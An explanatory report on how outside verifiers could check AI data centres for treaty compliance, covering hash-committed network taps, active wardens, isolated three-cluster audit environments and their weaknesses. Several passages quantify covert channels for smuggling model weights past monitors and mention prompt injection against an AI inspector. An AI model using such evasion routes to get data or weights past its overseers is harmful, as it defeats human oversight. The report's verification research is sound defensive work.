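# Third-party verification of AI compliance: isolated audits and the time it takes to detect violations

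## What an outside verifier has to establish

AI verification means checking that the people who build and run AI systems follow a rule, without relying on their word. The checker might be a regulator, an independent auditor, a treaty body or a rival government. The field is young and borrows from nuclear arms control and cryptography. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 on verifying frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Interest has grown since. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the request at length the following month.

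Suppose a data centre may serve only approved models and may not train new ones. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a customer's question. The same chips can do both, so a visitor walking past the racks cannot tell whether they are being used for training or inference, or which model is in use.

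The easiest check is to ask the operator. But an operator under competitive pressure has a motive to give a misleading answer, and Baker and colleagues cite press reports of leading AI companies that fell short of their safety commitments or rushed out products. The problem is worse between states. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a signatory that cannot check the others will assume the worst of them and cheat too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats self-reporting as a possible starting point but no substitute for external oversight. Independent scientists wrote that brief, published in June 2025, and it does not state a UN position.

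Letting inspectors see everything also fails, because it exposes the operator's secrets. Anyone who copies the weights has the product, and the stored prompts may include medical records or classified material. Human inspectors also remember what they see. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) contrasts them with software, which both sides can read in full before it runs and which can be built without any way to retain what it handles. An inspector from a country with its own AI laboratories could use the visit to spy on a rival, or go easy on the laboratories at home. The inspecting side has secrets too. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain the knowledge it tests for, and an operator who sees the questions in advance can prepare a model to pass them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this conflict the transparency-security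 tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance also makes a state less secure.

An inspector cannot verify compliance just by testing the public product as a customer. A model still in training is not available to customers, and an operator who recognises the test account can route its requests to an approved model.

### Provers, commitments and cheats

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, usually the company or state that runs the data centre, and the verifier is the outside party that checks whether the prover is complying. A workload is any job that runs on the AI chips, such as one training run or a day's worth of customer questions to one model.

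A hash commitment, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, lets the verifier check records without reading them all. Suppose the data centre answers a customer at 14:05. A device feeds the whole exchange into a standard mathematical function, which returns a string of 64 characters, and the verifier receives only the string. Nobody can work out the text from it. Designers mix in a secret random number because the verifier could otherwise guess short messages and test each guess. If the verifier asks for the exchange three months later, the prover has to produce a text that gives the same 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a different string, and finding a second text that matches would take more computing than is practical. A commitment prevents the prover from changing a record unnoticed, but it doesn't ensure that the record was true to begin with. A prover who controls the recording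 device can commit to an invented exchange or leave one out, and much of the engineering in this field aims to prevent this.

How much checking is enough depends on what sort of cheat the verifier expects. Most designs assume a covert adversary, a party that will cheat if it expects to stay unnoticed but wants to avoid being caught. An example is a company that would secretly train a forbidden model but would lose its licence and its customers if that came out. The verifier can check such a party by sampling, because a good chance of exposure can outweigh the gain from cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore lets the verifier choose how often to challenge records instead of requiring it to challenge every one. If a state has already decided to break out of a treaty and does not mind who knows it, verification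 can warn others, but the threat of exposure will not deter that state.

### Why the proposals count chips

In most proposals, the verifier accounts for the prover's computing power, or compute. If the verifier knows how many high-end chips the prover has and can match nearly all their working time to permitted workloads, little time remains for forbidden ones.

Baker and colleagues compared compute with other inputs to AI development by how specialised each is and how much physical space it takes. Algorithms and datasets are small enough to hide almost anywhere. Researchers also do work unrelated to AI, and many people can learn to do AI research. Electricity at this scale needs power plants, but it has so many uses that tracing it all would mean monitoring many unrelated activities. High-end AI chips are both specialised and bulky, and thousands of them usually sit together in large data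 centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that compute is necessary for frontier AI, measurable, and possible for suppliers to withhold, unlike an algorithm that has already spread. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, partly to keep verifiers out of small clusters and home computers. This suits the half of the example rule that forbids training, as long as the forbidden model is large. It suits the other half less well, because a few chips can serve an unapproved model to a few users, and Baker and colleagues concede that even a small deployment can be dangerous. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming processors are nearly as powerful as specialised AI chips. The threshold also becomes less effective as chips multiply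 and algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They think a regime could instead monitor the newest capabilities long enough for others to prepare defences.

### Four questions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, asks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. Baker and colleagues derived four questions from these two, which this section applies to the example.

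The verifier has to establish whether the declared uses are accurate. The operator may say that a cluster served approved model A when it ran a modified version of A or trained a new model.

The verifier has to establish whether the declared uses are permitted, because an operator can truthfully report that it served model B even if model B was never approved. This requires testing the model, data or code against the rule, and the test is only as good as the rule. A limit on training operations, for instance, may turn out to be a poor guide to danger.

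An outside verifier has to establish that every use of the known data centre is accounted for. Even if each declared workload is genuine and lawful, a third of the chips could be running an undeclared job at night.

A verifier has to establish whether there are hidden data centres. The forbidden training may take place in a building the verifier does not know about, in a concealed room of one it has visited, or across many small sites that together amount to a large data centre.

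If the rule binds only one building, the verifier can mostly ignore undeclared sites elsewhere. If it binds a company or a country, the verifier has to answer all four questions, because a cheater can choose which to exploit. Suppose a verifier would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in five. A rational cheater would build the hidden data centre, so the regime would catch the violation only about one time in five. Baker and colleagues use this weakest-link reasoning to judge proposals, but note that a prover might also combine several violations, each too small to notice. Some rules require less verification. Checking a cap on how many chips a country owns depends only on finding hidden clusters, and checking a promise to serve customers the model they paid for depends only on accuracy.

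### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. A complete version of any one layer could in principle be enough to answer all four questions, so using several would provide redundancy.

- On-chip security features would have the AI chips sign records of the code and data they ran.
- Network taps, separate devices on the cables, would log data that the chips exchange, so that the verifier could look for traffic the declared workloads do not explain.
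- Analog sensors would measure power draw and other physical signs of activity to estimate how much the chips computed, while trusted chips elsewhere reran samples of the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes would give staff a protected way to report violations, perhaps with a reward.
- Interviews would let the verifier question staff and look for accounts that do not fit together.
- National intelligence agencies would go on spying, with or without the prover's cooperation.

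The three technical layers could provide stronger evidence than the three that depend on people, but Baker and colleagues expect that provers could get around them until research advances substantially. Governments could start on the human layers much sooner, though how well these would work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Frontier AI has so far needed many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues warned that automation could reduce those numbers, and according to the Institute for Progress, each recent release of new models has taken over more research tasks that once involved people. The layers that governments could use soonest may therefore become less effective as AI improves, though people are still needed to build and run the data centres.

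### The audit chain

In designs that rely on hash commitments, an audit works roughly as follows. The prover declares its clusters and what they ran, in the example that a certain cluster served model A throughout March. While the cluster runs, devices that the prover cannot secretly alter record its activity as hash commitments, and the prover stores the underlying data. The verifier picks some of the commitments and demands the data behind them, which is called a challenge. The prover sends that data to an audit environment, an isolated computing facility that may release only an agreed, minimal result. Software there checks that the data match the commitments, repeats the computation to see whether model A gives the recorded answers, and tests whether the workload obeyed the rule. The facility then discloses the result, which may be only a yes or a no. If the answer is no, or the evidence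 is ambiguous, the verifier investigates, first by asking for clarification and then, if necessary, through closer inspection, more intrusive tests or a temporary shutdown of the suspect clusters. A prover gains little by refusing to hand over the data, since Baker and colleagues would let the verifier presume a violation, as nuclear inspectors do.

How much a disclosed result could leak depends heavily on its size. A single yes or no cannot leak a model's weights, which might take up terabytes. A report of a few kilobytes could not either, but Baker and colleagues point out that it might leak an algorithm or a little of the training data.

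### What is in force and what is proposed

EU law already provides for some outside scrutiny, though of a different kind. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates the European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models to 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission have independent experts evaluate a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows them access to weights, source code and the hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did, which keeps the tests secret.

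This is close to the full access that rival states would refuse each other. It can work within one legal system, where the experts owe a duty of confidentiality that courts can enforce. The powers also centre on a particular model and do not oblige a provider to account for every computation in a data centre. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that in 2026 Illinois enacted a requirement for annual independent audits of frontier developers, while California and Virginia took steps towards standards and licensing for auditors. Those auditors would examine safety procedures and legal compliance.

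The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have run a demonstration in which each side inspected the code and then ran it on data that neither revealed to the other. Harack thinks regulators could use the method at scale today on commercial models. He would not trust it with state secrets, because the chip features it relies on were not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

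The full chain has been proposed but not built. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the recording device and estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts on hardware-based verification between states, and their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

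The optimistic figures all depend on somebody doing the work. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress reported that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and that most of the promising technologies had no working prototype. It concluded that governments that wanted a reliable international agreement now would probably have to fall back on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres.

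## Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

An audit starts from a record of what the AI chips did. A recorder inside the chips would capture the most detail, but it would require new chips and trust in their manufacturer. Cankaya and colleagues instead propose placing recorders on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. Anyone who uses the chips has to send instructions in and get results out, so recorders on every cable would capture traces of both. The proposed recorder, the Secure Gateway Device, combines a network tap with a filter that removes hidden messages.

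### One request, in and out

The customer's question that arrives at 14:05 comes over the internet in packets, which are small blocks of encrypted data. A router at the edge of the data centre passes them to a gateway, which decrypts them. The Secure Gateway Device sits just behind the gateway, so it handles readable text. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device fingerprints the encrypted version and the prover has to keep the keys.

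Each packet has a payload, here the words of the question, and headers, which hold addresses and the numbers that two computers use to keep track of a connection. Some of those numbers are arbitrary, so whoever chooses them can use them to hide a message. For example, the customer's computer picks a port number to label its end of the connection. If an accomplice uses port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1, each request carries one hidden bit. At 1,000 requests a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. When the data centre opens a connection itself, it can choose from about 28,000 ports, so each connection can carry almost 15 hidden bits.

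The device therefore overwrites these fields to remove any hidden messages, which makes it what engineers call an active warden. It sets padding to zero and randomises port numbers and the number from which each connection starts counting its data. It uses random values rather than simpler fixed ones because an attacker who can predict the starting number can hijack the connection. The warden keeps a table of its changes, about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right port.

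A sender can also encode a message in the lengths of the gaps between packets. To counter this, the warden holds packets back briefly, for 10 milliseconds in the paper's example, and releases them on a fixed schedule.

A separate processor then computes a hash commitment over the payloads of a group of packets and sends it to the verifier on a dedicated fibre. The prover and the verifier each note when the hash arrives. The device sends no timestamp of its own because the last digits could carry hidden information, according to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's later working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

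The question meanwhile continues to the chips, and the model's reply returns by the same route. The device cleans and hashes the outgoing packets, and the gateway encrypts them and sends them to the customer. Chat services often send a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, so a single answer can produce hundreds of packets.

### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

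A warden that rewrites a rival's traffic could itself be used to spy. Either the prover or the verifier could send messages out through the warden's random numbers if allowed to choose them. A chip that both sides trust would solve this, but nobody knows how to make one for hostile states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any components. Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, surveyed ways to check chips for sabotage and concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

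The Secure Gateway Device instead uses processors that only one side trusts and lets the other side check their output. For the random numbers, the two sides run a coin-flip protocol. Each side's machine picks a number and sends a hash commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, the machines reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's, and the result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random. The machines prepare these values in bulk and the warden uses them in strict order, so both sides know which value belongs in the next packet and can check that the warden used it.

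They check with passive optical splitters. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibres so that part of the light from one passes into the other. A splitter has no software or circuitry to corrupt, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. One splitter sits on the fibre that carries hashes to the verifier and gives the prover a copy of every bit. The prover already has the underlying traffic, so it recomputes each hash and compares it with the copy. If the verifier's processor inserted a fragment of model weights among the hashes, the prover would see a mismatch.

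The verifier's processor could leak information through the timing of correct hashes or by varying the light that carries them. The hashes therefore pass through a re-timing device that the prover controls. Because the prover could tamper with them there, another splitter behind the re-timer sends a copy back to the verifier's processor, which compares it with the hashes it sent. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls this "watching the watchers" and describes how the team worked it out at a research challenge on technical AI governance.

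The same method covers the main cable, where a verifier's device might edit a customer's text as well as delay it. In the research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) proposes putting splitters on both sides of the device so that the prover can compare what went in with what came out. It is still undecided what should happen when two processors disagree. The side that spots a mismatch needs an alarm that a hostile state cannot block or exploit, and nobody has designed one yet.

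### What the prover has to keep

The verifier holds only hashes, so the prover has to store the text behind them for as long as the agreement allows challenges. The prover also needs an index of which text each hash covers, because a hash can end partway through an answer. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave in sequence. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover has to produce both questions and both answers and show where in the second answer the hash ends.

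The number of packets that share a hash is a compromise between storage and the amount of computation repeated in each check. Hashing every packet separately would let the verifier check very small pieces of work, but it would also mean storing about 200 petabytes of hashes a year for a large data centre. With one hash a month, a single challenge would mean repeating a month of computation. Very small groups are also unsafe because the text behind a hash becomes easy to guess. A packet with one token has only about 200,000 possible contents, the size of a model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each packet or hashing, say, 100 packets together.

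In the later working paper, Cankaya simplifies the tap further. It does not recognise files or messages, so a single hash may cover part of one customer's answer and part of someone's file download. The prover supplies a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each question or file. The verifier does not have to trust the manifest, because the audit environment checks it against the hashes.

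To estimate storage needs, Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second around the clock. At 200 bytes per token, that makes 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing this on 28-terabyte hard drives at €500 each would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. This excludes servers, spare copies and electricity. But almost all of those bytes are identical formatting around single tokens, so compression or better packaging could shrink the total by several orders of magnitude.

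Cost therefore looks like a minor obstacle, and privacy may be a bigger one. Cankaya expects that a prover could technically keep its inference traffic and training data indefinitely, but notes that the law on retention varies. Many privacy-focused AI services protect customers by keeping no logs and erasing data at once, so they could not answer a challenge three months later.

### Taps at the edge and taps between racks

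Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic between machines inside it east-west. The Secure Gateway Device handles north-south traffic. East-west traffic runs over a storage network, which connects the chips to stored data, and a compute network, which carries intermediate results between chips. The table gives Cankaya's estimates for a standard unit of 256 Hopper chips. The costs are for parts, as a share of the whole data centre's cost.

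| Place of the tap | What it can reveal | Traffic per unit | Way of recording | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Questions, answers, commands, files sent in or out | About 0.8 gigabits a second | Hash everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Which datasets and models the chips load, and when they save a model in training | About 3,000 gigabits a second, if units share taps | Hash everything | 0.3–0.5% |
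| Compute network | The numbers that chips exchange during training or inference | Up to 204,800 gigabits a second | Keep random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

Recording traffic at a data centre's edge is cheap because text takes little bandwidth. A site with 200,000 chips, all serving chat customers, would send out only about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya had no data on what else crosses a real data centre's edge, such as maintenance traffic and file transfers, so he multiplied the figure by 100. Even then, the parts for the recording equipment would cost $885,000, compared with roughly $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

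The compute network of a single unit can carry more than 250,000 times as much data as the unit sends over the edge, which is too much to store. Storing only hashes would not help, because the prover would have to regenerate the discarded data bit for bit. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every optical link between units and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01 percent of the traffic would be useful, because the prover cannot predict which link the switch will pick, and each sample is a long list of numbers that practically no other computation would produce. The verifier can then check whether the declared workload would have produced those numbers.

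Training is harder to record than inference because a large training run spans more chips. A model can serve customers from a few hundred chips, so the verifier can draw a perimeter around that group and hash the text that crosses it. A large training run connects tens or hundreds of such groups, which constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights. The verifier can enlarge the perimeter to enclose the whole cluster, but then it can't observe the training itself. Or it can keep the perimeters small and tap the gradient traffic, but then it has to sample that traffic rather than record all of it.

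A training run that spans several sites adds another difficulty, because gradients leaving one site might go to chips the verifier doesn't know about. A reader commenting on Cankaya's working paper suggested requiring every hash that leaves one monitored site to match a hash arriving at another.

Sampling can also miss traffic inside a rack, where chips often communicate over copper wire. Electrical signals can't be split with glass as light can. A copper tap would need the cooperation of the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters, and Cankaya expects at least a year before production could start. This blind spot is growing as manufacturers pack more chips into each rack. Cankaya estimates that Nvidia's planned NVL576 rack could train an early-2026 frontier model on its own. Google's pods connect more than 9,000 chips with an optical system that is also hard to tap, so taps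 outside a pod could miss an entire training run.

The supply of optical switches is a further constraint. At one switch per 256 chips, covering the world's AI chips as of early 2026 would take about 58,600 switches, and the industry made around 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore proposes installing edge taps first, storage taps over the following months, and compute taps over several years.

### What edge taps miss

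An edge tap records what leaves the building but not the computation inside it, so a prover could run forbidden training there and the hashes would not reveal it until somebody tried to use the result. To benefit without detection, the prover has to get instructions in, run the job unnoticed, and get the results out.

An accomplice can easily send instructions into the data centre by hiding them in a prompt, because customers may type any text and upload any picture. A warden could in principle rephrase each prompt while keeping its meaning, but that might make the answers worse, and Cankaya and colleagues leave inbound traffic unrestricted. Their design therefore depends on limiting what leaves the data centre, and they estimate how much information could still get out.

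The prover can leak data by faking a hardware failure that cuts off an answer at a chosen token, but at normal failure rates this leaks only about 1,000 bits a day. Packet timing could leak more, and the order in which packets for different customers leave could leak far more, unless the warden also fixes the order and the number of packets per connection.

The biggest leak is the model's answers. Models usually pick words with some randomness, which lets the prover choose words that encode a message. Re-execution, the repeat run in the audit environment, removes most of that freedom. But the checker has to tolerate some deviation because of small rounding differences between runs, so about 0.1 bits per token can still leak. Across 200,000 chips that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the prover controls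 every answer and every chip is busy. Written compactly, a token takes 16 to 32 bits, so the leak has room for one secret token in every 160 to 320 public ones. That is well above Cankaya's threshold for concern, an admittedly arbitrary one in 1,000.

If re-execution could reproduce answers exactly, this leak would close. Cankaya guesses that strict rules on the remaining traffic could then limit the total to around 100 bits a second, and calls the real figure the most important unknown about edge taps. At 100 bits a second, a terabyte would take about 2,500 years to leave. But about a megabyte of text could get out each day, so the method protects against theft of a large model much better than against secret research whose result fits on a page.

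All of these figures assume that nothing bypasses the device. If data could leave through a forgotten cable, a hidden radio or a signal on the power line, the hashes would no longer be evidence that the record is complete. The Secure Gateway Device provides neither shielding nor physical inspection, so both have to be added to rule out such routes.

### What engineers have built

Nobody has built the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that processed about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Most of the parts exist separately. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial tapping devices to record and time its network traffic, partly because regulators need evidence against traders who hide what they do. Xing and colleagues built an active warden from a programmable network switch in 2020, but their design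 assumes that one party owns and trusts the warden. For use between rival states, Cankaya and colleagues would want a warden hard-wired in simpler circuits that are easier to inspect, which no one has built.

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the most relevant test of the hashing step. A server with 32 processor cores hashed live traffic on a 400-gigabit link. It kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more but fell behind on packets of 512 bytes or less, which include those carrying single chat tokens. A cheaper approach, using a network card with its own processor, levelled off at 162 gigabits a second. A full server for every link would be impractical in a building with 10,000 links, so Amodo plans to try reprogrammable chips next.

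The two fastest methods tested also fit the splitter design poorly, because both use a secret key. If only the verifier has the key, the prover cannot recompute the hashes to check them. If the prover has it too, neither method is guaranteed to prevent the prover from constructing two records with the same hash. BLAKE3, the only method tested that needs no key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

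By summer 2026 other work had progressed from written proposals to building and testing. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. *Fides*, an open-source project, imitates a hashing tap in software, using simulated chip activity. Its documentation cites Amodo's assessment that work on new types of tap had not started and that work on wardens against side channels was not on track.

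## Isolated audit environments that neither side has to trust

Suppose that three months after the customer's question at 14:05, the verifier challenges the hash that covers it. The prover has kept the text, but somebody has to read it, rerun model A on it and decide whether the exchange obeyed the rule. Neither side can do this alone, because the verifier would see the prover's secrets and the prover could lie about the result.

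*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early proposal to audit workloads in a "mutually trusted data centre". The prover gives the facility whatever it needs to repeat a workload, including code, data and saved copies of the weights. The facility repeats parts of the workload and reports only whether they match the prover's declaration. It could also be used to answer other agreed questions, such as what architecture a model has or whether the model achieved the test scores its developer reported.

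Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such a facility as medium and expect development to take one to six years. They note that by the time states need an agreement, the code and weights may be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. They also doubt that rivals could come to trust each other's existing chips. Instead, the parties could limit how much data leaves the building and staff it with people who live on site and have little outside contact. That would take more political will but less new technology. Harack and colleagues later proposed combining a similar facility with simple verification hardware inside ordinary data centres.

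### Why rivals may never share a chip

Cankaya recommends that the field largely give up on building processors that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build such electronics, and by his account they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A manufacturer could also sabotage parts other than the main processor, such as the complicated chip that turns light into bits in the receiver at the end of an optical cable.

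Commercial chips with protected modes, the subject of the next section, do not solve this problem because both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that signed statements from hardware inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own when that adversary is a state.

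A state can more easily trust chips that its own industry made, although securing even a domestic supply chain takes years. Cankaya's design therefore lets each side bring its own computers. Both sides have to inspect only simple physical parts, such as glass splitters and metal enclosures. He published the design in June 2026 as a working paper meant to invite disagreement, and nobody has built the complete system.

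### One challenge, step by step

The audit environment is inside the prover's data centre, so the challenged records never leave the site, even in encrypted form. It contains at least three small computer clusters, including one supplied by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster has its own air gap, meaning its only network connections are a few monitored optical links for inputs and outputs.

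The verifier's challenge, which names the hash to examine, arrives on one of these links. A link between the verifier's headquarters and a room full of the prover's secrets would be an obvious way to send stolen data out, so it must carry light only inwards. The sending end has a laser and no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector and no laser. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. Engineers call this kind of one-way link a data diode. The prover also puts splitters on both sides of the isolator and watches for any signal going the wrong way.

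The prover then enters the question, the answer, the relevant part of its manifest and the technical details needed to repeat the computation. Splitters copy every input to all three clusters, so the prover cannot give its own cluster one version of the record and the verifier's cluster another.

Each cluster now works alone. It reassembles the packets, recomputes their hashes and compares them with those in the challenge. It checks the manifest, runs model A on the question and compares the result with the recorded answer. Finally, it runs the screening programs, which test whether the job was really inference, whether the model was on the approved list and whether the customer used it for a forbidden purpose.

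The three clusters compare their verdicts, and no output leaves unless the verdicts match. The hardware and software should differ as much as possible between clusters, because a flaw common to all three would defeat the comparison. The verdicts still have to be identical, bit for bit. Using a very short message in a fixed format makes that easy and leaves little room for hidden information.

The agreed verdict leaves through a filter that the prover controls. The filter works like the re-timing device for a network tap's hashes. It converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything the verifier's cluster had encoded in the light's colour or brightness. A splitter behind the filter again lets that cluster detect a change to the verdict.

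*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design that Cankaya reviewed, describes the audit's output as a signed message stating that the exchange was within the treaty and that the stored inputs reproduced the recorded output. Cankaya would limit the release after a clean audit to the hashes that the verifier had challenged. After a violation, the message could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

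An audit can also end early. If the prover cannot produce the record, or the record does not match its hash, the prover fails the challenge. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the clusters disagree with each other, they release no verdict and an investigation begins. *If you can't trust then verify* uses the neutral party's computer only at this stage, to judge how serious the apparent violation is, and suggests that a treaty could instead provide for a team of people to examine the data. In Cankaya's version, the neutral cluster takes part in every audit.

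### A small controller and a fast machine

Each cluster needs AI chips to repeat a large model's computation in reasonable time. These are among the most complicated chips made, and a verifier without an advanced chip industry might have to buy them from the prover's own country. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into a small controller (the "instructor"), which its owner has to trust, and a fast machine (the "executor"), which nobody has to trust. The controller does only simple jobs, such as comparing bits, so engineers could prove mathematically that its logic is correct. The fast machine can use ordinary AI chips.

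The verifier's controller receives the question asked at 14:05, the weights of model A and the recorded result. It passes the question and the weights to the fast machine but withholds the recorded result. The fast machine runs the model, and the controller compares its output with the recorded result. Suppose the prover had used a forbidden model instead of model A, and had also sabotaged the verifier's AI chips before delivery. To hide the violation, the sabotaged chips would have to return the forbidden model's result, but they never receive it. A one-word answer would be easy to guess, so the controller can instead compare activations, which are the long lists of numbers a model computes to produce each word and are practically impossible to guess.

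The method depends on keeping the recorded result out of the inputs, which the prover also supplies. The prover could try to hide the result in the technical details that accompany the record, for instance in digits that don't affect the computation. The controller would have to restrict the inputs as strictly as the exit filter restricts the outputs. Sabotaged chips could also return wrong numbers to make an honest record look false, but the other clusters would then disagree, which would cause a dispute rather than a false conviction.

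Cankaya thinks engineers could build nearly all of this from parts already on sale. The likely exception is the controller, which may need custom circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

### Deciding whether a use was permitted

Whether model A produced a certain answer and whether model A is on the approved list are factual questions, but deciding whether the answer helped someone commit fraud requires judgement. The design does not specify which screening programs to use, and the parties can replace them without changing the hardware. They can also re-examine old records with newer programs, so a cheater would have to evade future programs as well as current ones.

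A language model could serve as the inspector. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a version of Anthropic's Claude read measurements such as a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use, then judged whether the chip was training or running a model and how large the model was. He also cites *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This protocol relies on the protected chip modes that Cankaya's design avoids.

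Text in the examined files can contain instructions that mislead an AI inspector, an attack known as prompt injection. False alarms may be the larger problem. Cankaya's case for sampling assumes a covert adversary, one that loses if the verifier catches it even once. But if the inspector often flags innocent conversations, a cheater can make its violations resemble the usual false alarms and wait for the verifier to start ignoring such alarms. A list of approved models does not have this weakness, so the design is more convincing for enforcing that sort of rule than for enforcing a ban on particular uses.

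The controllers can refuse any program that both sides have not signed, which lets the prover check what a program does before it accesses the records. But a verifier may want to keep some tests secret, such as a test for biological weapons knowledge. Both sides' clusters have to run the same test so that the results can be compared. The secret test would therefore run on hardware that the prover built, inside the prover's building, and the isolation would have to protect the verifier's secrets as well as the prover's.

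### Four properties and how each could fail

The audit environment has to give the verifier a correct result, keep the prover's data confidential, prevent hidden messages in the output, and make it hard for anyone to block an audit. Different components meet each of these requirements.

| Property | Who relies on it | What secures it | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Verifier | The verifier's own cluster, and the copy it gets from behind the exit filter | A violation passes as compliant |
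| Confidentiality | Prover | The air gaps, the shielding and the one-way link for challenges | The verifier obtains weights or user data |
| No hidden output | Prover | The short fixed format, the comparison of verdicts and the exit filter | A genuine verdict also carries stolen data |
| Resistance to blocking | Verifier | The rule that a missing verdict starts an investigation | The prover stalls audits and blames faults |

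A wrong verdict is easier to repair than a leak. The prover still has the record, so the verifier can examine it again with better equipment, but nobody can take back stolen weights. To forge a verdict, the prover would have to break into the verifier's cluster and the third party's at the same time and make both produce the same false message. Cankaya concedes that a state could practise this in secret on a replica. But a failed attempt on the real system would leave a disagreement or a missing verdict that the verifier could notice.

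Comparing the verdicts protects the prover but can also leak a little information. The verifier can program its cluster to give a wrong verdict. The clusters then disagree, nothing leaves, and the verifier learns one bit from the lack of output. One bit is too little to steal a model, but enough to answer a yes-or-no question. For example, the verifier could program its cluster to give a wrong verdict whenever a record mentions a certain person.

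The leak could be larger if the cluster can store data from one audit to the next. If it can choose which one of 1,000 audits to spoil, that choice can carry about ten bits, because 1,000 is roughly 2^10. Wiping the memory between audits, one of Cankaya's proposed defences, would help. He also proposes that both sides agree on a maximum fault rate, above which they would investigate. This limit is hard to set, because ordinary breakdowns would cause diplomatic incidents if it were too low, and both sides would have room to cheat if it were too high.

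The prover owns the building and the power supply, so no component can physically prevent it from blocking an audit. The design can only make blocking visible, because the verifier expects a verdict for every challenge and will notice if one is missing.

### Parts that exist and parts that do not

Arms control researchers have built small audit environments before. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analysed radiation measurements from nuclear warheads. It ran software that both sides had developed on simple hardware that both could inspect. The inspectors saw only whether the warhead had passed. A similar device, TRIS, used custom hardware for a single logical operation. Both systems did far less computing than a large language model requires, so their designers could keep the hardware simple enough to inspect.

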